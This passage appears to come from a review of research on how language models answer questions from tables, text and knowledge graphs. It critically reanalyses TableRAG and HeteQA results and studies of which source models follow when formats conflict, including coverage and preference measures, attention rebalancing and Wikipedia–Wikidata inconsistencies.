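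|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.2 | 44.9 | 40.4 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.6 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1 | 37.7 | 36.8 | 44.0 |

TableRAG gained 10 to 15 points on questions that need one source. For Claude, that is 29 more correct answers out of 247, too many to be luck. The results are much weaker for questions that need several sources. There are only 57 of these, so each is worth almost 2 points. The percentages for TableRAG with Claude and DeepSeek fit 54 questions, which suggests that three are missing from those runs. On the questions that need several sources, Claude got 23 right with pieces in the prompt and 22 with TableRAG.

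The gain on single-source questions shows that querying a whole table works better than reading fragments of it, but it doesn't show that models misread serialised tables. Many of the questions ask for a total, a percentage or a ranking over the whole table, and a long table doesn't always fit into the three retrieved pieces. Yu and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a system calculates a percentage from only the retrieved rows, so it would get the question wrong even if it read those rows perfectly.

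Results on WikiTQ support this explanation. Its tables are often short enough that the prompt includes most or all of a table. Claude scored 82.6% with pieces in the prompt and 84.6% with TableRAG, a difference of only 2 points. It scored 6.2% with no documents, so it wasn't answering from memory. Queries helped the other models more, by 5 points for DeepSeek and 12 for Qwen, which suggests that weaker models gain more from not having to calculate.

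HeteQA also favours queries by design. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions by combining database operations, and the researchers discarded any question whose code didn't run. Every question therefore began as one a query can answer, which isn't true of everything people ask about a table. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek, replacing the database queries with Markdown tables in the prompt lowered accuracy on both HeteQA and HybridQA. The queries mattered more on HeteQA, and the text search mattered more on HybridQA.

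None of these experiments gave a model the same facts in prose, so they can't show whether the difficulty is specific to tables. Earlier results suggest that much of it isn't, since the models Oh and colleagues tested did badly on sums in both formats.

Writing code doesn't always help. TableGPT2, a table-tuned model that writes Python, scored 35.6% on HeteQA's single-source questions, close to what Claude and DeepSeek scored by reading pieces of tables. It scored only 16.7% on questions that also needed text. Table size seems to matter a lot. On the film questions from Park and colleagues, where tables average about 10,000 rows, HProPro, which writes programs, had an F1 score of 47.1 and ODYSSEY 24.2. On the hospital questions, where tables average 200 rows, ODYSSEY scored 54.2 and HProPro 41.0.

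## When a passage and a table or graph disagree

In most questions that combine articles with tables, the sources complement each other. When the sources contradict each other, a model may neglect one that it reads well on its own, so conflicts need to be tested separately.

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models a list of 16 timestamped risk scores, a short summary in words, or both, and asked whether the next score would be above or below 0.5. Given only one source, every model was nearly always right. The researchers then paired each list with a summary of a different list that pointed the other way. The four Qwen3 models mostly followed the numbers, and some of them scored below chance (50%) when the summary was right. Llama 3 and Mistral leaned towards the summary, and Gemma 2 was the most balanced. Most models also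 gave more weight to whichever source came last.

### Coverage and preference

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, use two measures for such cases. The dual coverage rate is the share of answers that report both claims. The format preference ratio is the share of one-sided answers that follow the first source. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about tables and passages that disagree. Ten answers report both claims, 36 follow the table and 54 follow the text:

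```
dual coverage rate      = 10 / (10 + 36 + 54) = 0.10
format preference ratio = 36 / (36 + 54)      = 0.40
```

A ratio of 0.5 would mean the model doesn't lean either way. The ratio leaves out answers that report both claims. It would therefore also be 0.40 if 80 answers reported both, 8 followed the table and 12 followed the text, although the lean would then affect far fewer answers. Low coverage doesn't prove that the model overlooked a source, since it may have read both and chosen one.

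### Contradictory pairs in four formats

Liu and colleagues took 4,000 facts from ConflictBank, a public collection of conflicting claims. Each fact comes with three counterclaims, which gives 12,000 contradictory pairs, and every claim has a supporting passage. GPT-4o-mini converted some of the passages into tables, triples or infoboxes (the boxes of labelled facts beside Wikipedia articles), and the rest stayed as text. In a manual check of 600 conversions, 98.7% preserved the facts.

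*The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) reports signs that models fall back on memory when the facts in a database have been altered. Wang and Liu changed facts about players, clubs and countries, then asked ten models 214 matched questions about the original and altered versions. Beforehand, they asked each model every question 16 times without any evidence, and dropped the question if the model ever gave the true fact. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GLM-4 9B, two Gemma 2 models and four Qwen3 models.

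Liu and colleagues also put the two pieces of evidence in random order. GPT-4o-mini then judged which claim each answer supported and agreed with human judgments on 599 of 600 answers.

Average coverage over the six pairs of different formats ranged from 3% for GLM-4 to 24% for Gemma 2 27B. The next table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the published counts.

| Formats of the two pieces of evidence | Answers that report both claims, % |
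|---|---|
| Infobox and text | 8 |
| Infobox and triples | 10 |
| Triples and text | 11 |
| Table and triples | 12 |
| Table and text | 13 |
| Infobox and table | 24 |
| Text and text | 30 |

When both pieces of evidence were in the same structured format, coverage was between 28% and 53%. Coverage for an infobox paired with a table was nearly as high as for two texts. Infoboxes and tables look alike because both contain short labelled values in Wikipedia's markup, so models seem more likely to mention both claims when the evidence looks similar.

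The low figures partly reflect the prompt, which asked for a concise answer and did not mention that the sources might disagree. A model that gives one short answer is following this instruction. But the prompt can't explain why coverage was so much lower when the sources were in different formats than when both were text, assuming the researchers used the same prompt in both cases.

### Which format the models followed

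In this first experiment, Liu and colleagues found that models favoured text and triples over tables and infoboxes. In a later one, they put the same facts in the structured version and the text to isolate the effect of format. The average preference ratio against text was 0.398 for tables, 0.336 for triples and 0.235 for infoboxes. Tables ranked above triples, the reverse of the first result.

The published counts let us compare these ratios with a further test in which GPT-4o-mini had to include exactly four facts in each structured version. The first and last columns are calculated from those counts.

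| Format, against text | First experiment | Matched entries | Exactly four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 0.51 | 0.336 | 0.33 |
| Table | 0.27 | 0.398 | 0.24 |
| Infobox | 0.29 | 0.235 | 0.23 |

The amount of detail is probably part of the explanation. The first experiment did not limit the number of facts. In the paper's examples of such conversions, one passage about a politician became a table with a single row, and another became ten triples. Models might have favored the triples because they contained more facts.

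This doesn't explain why models also preferred triples to tables when each had exactly four facts. The ratios for triples and infoboxes barely differ between the last two columns, but the ratio for tables is much higher with matched entries, so the two tests probably used different tables. Liu and colleagues describe an entry as a table row or a triple, but in their prompt they ask for a number of facts, and a table with four rows can hold many more facts than four triples. Models followed text more often than tables or infoboxes in all three tests, but it's unclear from these results whether they prefer tables or triples.

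Even that may be a preference for detail rather than for sentences. The passages were long and vivid. One describes a politician's heels clicking on a marble floor before it mentions her job, but the table made from it keeps only her name, position, city and responsibilities. A model that favours whichever source has more detail would usually choose the passage.

### More entries and broken syntax

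Liu and colleagues found that adding irrelevant detail to a source made models more likely to believe it. Every version of a source contained the claim in question, so most of the extra facts had nothing to do with the question. When a table with 12 entries disagreed with one that had 4, the models followed the longer table in about two thirds of their one-sided answers. Against text, the ratio for triples rose from 0.33 with four facts to 0.47 with twelve, and tables and infoboxes gained slightly less.

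The researchers also damaged the syntax by randomly replacing brackets, colons and separators, each with a probability of 45% or 90%. They conclude that models consistently favour well-formed data and that their preference for structured data over text falls sharply when the syntax is broken. The effects in the raw counts are much smaller. Given a clean and a heavily damaged version, the models followed the clean one in about 53% of one-sided answers for tables, 56% for infoboxes and 48% for triples, so they slightly preferred the damaged triples. When tables were set against text, heavy damage lowered the ratio from 0.38 to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.44 to 0.42 for Llama 3.1 8B. Repairing broken tables, which the paper recommends, would probably do little to change which source a model follows.

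### Rebalancing attention

Liu and colleagues measured how much attention Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each piece of evidence. The models reported both claims less often when their attention was more unequal (the rank correlations were −0.31, −0.37 and −0.54).

However, Liu and colleagues report that in 82.35% of cases, models favoured the source they gave less attention. That is 14 out of 17, and the study had 18 combinations of model and format pair, so the figure probably counts combinations rather than individual answers. More attention doesn't necessarily help with a single table either. The models that Wang and colleagues tested gave slightly more attention to HTML than to Markdown but were about equally accurate with both.

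The researchers then changed the attention weights as the model wrote its answer. At each step, they added up the attention on each piece of evidence and scaled the weights so that both totals equaled their average. If one piece had 0.30 and the other 0.10, both ended up with 0.20, so the weights on the first shrank by a third and those on the second doubled.

Coverage increased after the rebalancing for all six format pairs in all three models. Averaged over the pairs, it rose from 8.5% to 13.9% for Qwen, from 6.0% to 6.9% for Mistral and from 29.4% to 36.2% for Llama. The reported p-value of about 0.016 is the smallest that a one-sided test on six pairs can give, so it reflects only that all six increased. Mistral's gain is too small to matter in practice. Llama's starting coverage was about twice the 14% measured in the main experiment, perhaps because one of the two experiments used a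 compressed version of the model. That difference is larger than the effect of the rebalancing.

Making the model attend equally to both sources hardly changed the preference ratio. The model became somewhat more likely to mention both, but when it chose one, it still tended to choose the same format as before. Liu and colleagues suggest that this preference comes from pretraining, though they did not test any model's training data.

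### When a preference is an error

Preferring one format is an error only if the other source is right. Liu and colleagues scored which claim the model followed, not whether the claim was true, and nothing in the prompt could show which claim was true. Some of the claims don't conflict. In the paper's examples, one claim is that a politician is a provincial deputy in Barcelona, another is that she held that post from 2035 to 2042, and a third is that she is a member of the European Parliament. All three could be true at different times.

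The study also depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which converted the evidence, judged the answers and was one of the ten models tested. The other nine were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger Qwen3 models did not report both claims more often than smaller ones.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested newer models on conflicts with a known right answer. They took questions from WebQSP and CWQ, the two Freebase collections that Xu and colleagues also used. Three people checked the triples leading to each answer, and the matching text came from Wikipedia. The researchers created each conflict by having a language model invent a plausible wrong answer, which they put into either the triples or a new Wikipedia-style text. The prompt included a warning that the sources might conflict.

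On 802 questions that either source could answer alone, the share of exactly right answers was as follows, in percent:

| Model | Both sources right | Triples wrong | Text wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3 | 32.1 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4 | 30.3 | 53.4 |
| o3-mini | 86.9 | 38.0 | 52.6 |
| Mistral-Large-2512 | 78.2 | 29.3 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 7.6 | 52.4 |

All twelve models in the study did worse when the triples were wrong than when the text was wrong, which suggests that they relied more on triples. Zhao and colleagues think this is because triples are short and explicit. The study's design may also contribute. Its questions came from the graph, so a triple often answers one directly, while the text mentions the same fact somewhere in a paragraph about the answer.

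The difference in scores between the two conditions shows which source the model leans towards. The scores don't measure how well models detect bad evidence, because a reader who doesn't already know the answer has little basis for choosing. Picking a source at random would give the right answer half the time in both conditions.

The F1 scores give some credit for listing both options, so they can be roughly compared with Liu and colleagues' results. GPT-5.1's F1 was 46.7 with wrong triples and 68.5 with wrong text. If every question had a single right answer, GPT-5.1 would have listed both options in about 22% to 25% of its answers and followed the triples in 59% to 69% of the rest. Some questions have several right answers, so these are only estimates. By these estimates, a much stronger model, even when warned, reported both claims only about a quarter of the time.

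### Changing the side a model takes

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering raised exact match for 11 of the 12 models when the triples were wrong. When the text was wrong, it helped the stronger models and hurt weaker ones such as Qwen3-8B. In one example, the triples correctly give Richard Nixon's place of death as New York City, but a 213-word passage about Los Angeles says he died there. GPT-4o listed both cities when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it chose Los Angeles, citing the text's more detailed context. This resembles the preference for longer tables.

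Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-stage prompt, in which the model first lists every candidate answer with an explanation and only then chooses. On the same 802 questions, it nearly removed the lean towards triples:

| Model | Triples wrong, direct | Triples wrong, two-stage | Text wrong, direct | Text wrong, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 43.1 | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| o3-mini | 38.0 | 39.8 | 52.6 | 38.8 |

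GPT-4o gained more in one condition than it lost in the other, so its average rose by about 3 points. o3-mini's average fell by 6. Listing candidates made the models more even-handed, but it didn't reliably help them find the right answer.

On 430 further questions that need facts from both sources, ten of the twelve models instead lost more points from wrong text than from wrong triples. Zhao and colleagues write that wrong triples consistently do more damage in both settings, but their figures support this only for questions that one source can answer.

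### Labels, dates and repetition

Format is only one of the cues that determine which claim a model follows. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) kept format constant by giving 13 open models two Markdown tables that differed in one attribute of a fictional person, building or company, and then attributed the tables to invented sources. All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without, and 11 favored both governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Repeating the claim from the less favored source could reverse the preference.

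The researchers also let the models say the question could not be answered, which was the sensible response when neither table had a source. Qwen2.5 32B gave this option an average probability of 59%, but OLMo 2 7B gave it 0.2%. Most models still usually chose a table.

Carletti and colleagues found that most models followed the more recent source when it was also right. Models responded less to signs of poor quality, such as a note that the observations were corrupted or a list with half its numbers missing. A forecast from an outside tool had the strongest effect. When the correct evidence came first and a wrong forecast followed, Qwen3 and Gemma models often had near-zero accuracy. Llama and Mistral were much less affected.

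Qwen3 models favoured numbers over a summary in the test by Carletti and colleagues, but favoured passages over tables in the test by Liu and colleagues. The summaries in the first test never gave a figure, while the passages in the second were detailed. A model's preference between prose and structured data therefore seems to depend on what each source contains, and a ratio from one test may not apply to another.

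### How Wikipedia tables and Wikidata differ

Researchers created nearly all of these conflicts artificially, but Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, looked for existing differences between Wikipedia and Wikidata. They collected 2,870 questions whose answers come from Wikipedia tables and infoboxes, some with accompanying text. A language model turned each question into a Wikidata query, which they ran on a copy from May 2025. They then compared the Wikipedia and Wikidata answers, using simple rules for the clear cases and another language model for the rest.

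With the largest model, Qwen3-235B, about 1,340 questions produced a Wikidata answer that could be compared. The two answers were related as follows:

| Relation | Share, % | Example (Wikipedia, then Wikidata) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 38.6 | King of England in 1756: George II; George II of Great Britain |
| Wikidata more precise or complete | 11.3 | Release of *Chariots of Fire*: 1981; six dates |
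| Table more precise or complete | 9.4 | Cast of *Pirates of the Caribbean*: seven actors; Johnny Depp |
| Answer changed over time | 2.0 | Finale of *Designated Survivor*: May 2018; June 2019 |
| Different answer | 38.7 | Elevation of Dakar: 22 m; 10 m |

In total, 61.4% of the answers did not fully match, but not all of these are contradictions between the two sources. The "different answer" group includes cases where the model wrote a bad query or Wikidata had no way to record the fact. For a question about the most passing yards in an American football game, the table gives 554 yards, while the query returned the name of the player who holds the record. The size of the group also depends on the model that writes the queries, at 46.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model, 40.9% with a 30-billion one and 38.7% with the largest. The sources were the same each time, so at least some of the different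 answers must come from the queries.

One person checked 80 of the labels and found that all of them correctly described the relation between the two answers. The check didn't cover whether the Wikidata queries were correct, so it doesn't show how many of the different answers are real conflicts.

The middle three groups, 22.7% of the total, are easier to interpret, and in most of them neither source is wrong. Each source was more complete about equally often, so a model that always trusted tables or always trusted the graph would regularly miss something. The 2018 season finale was the last episode until the series was renewed. Even Dakar's two elevations may both be correct, because Wei and colleagues suggest that they refer to different places in the city. The most useful answer would give both heights and explain the difference. That answer would count as reporting both claims under the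 dual coverage rate, but it would be wrong under an exact-match score based on either source alone.
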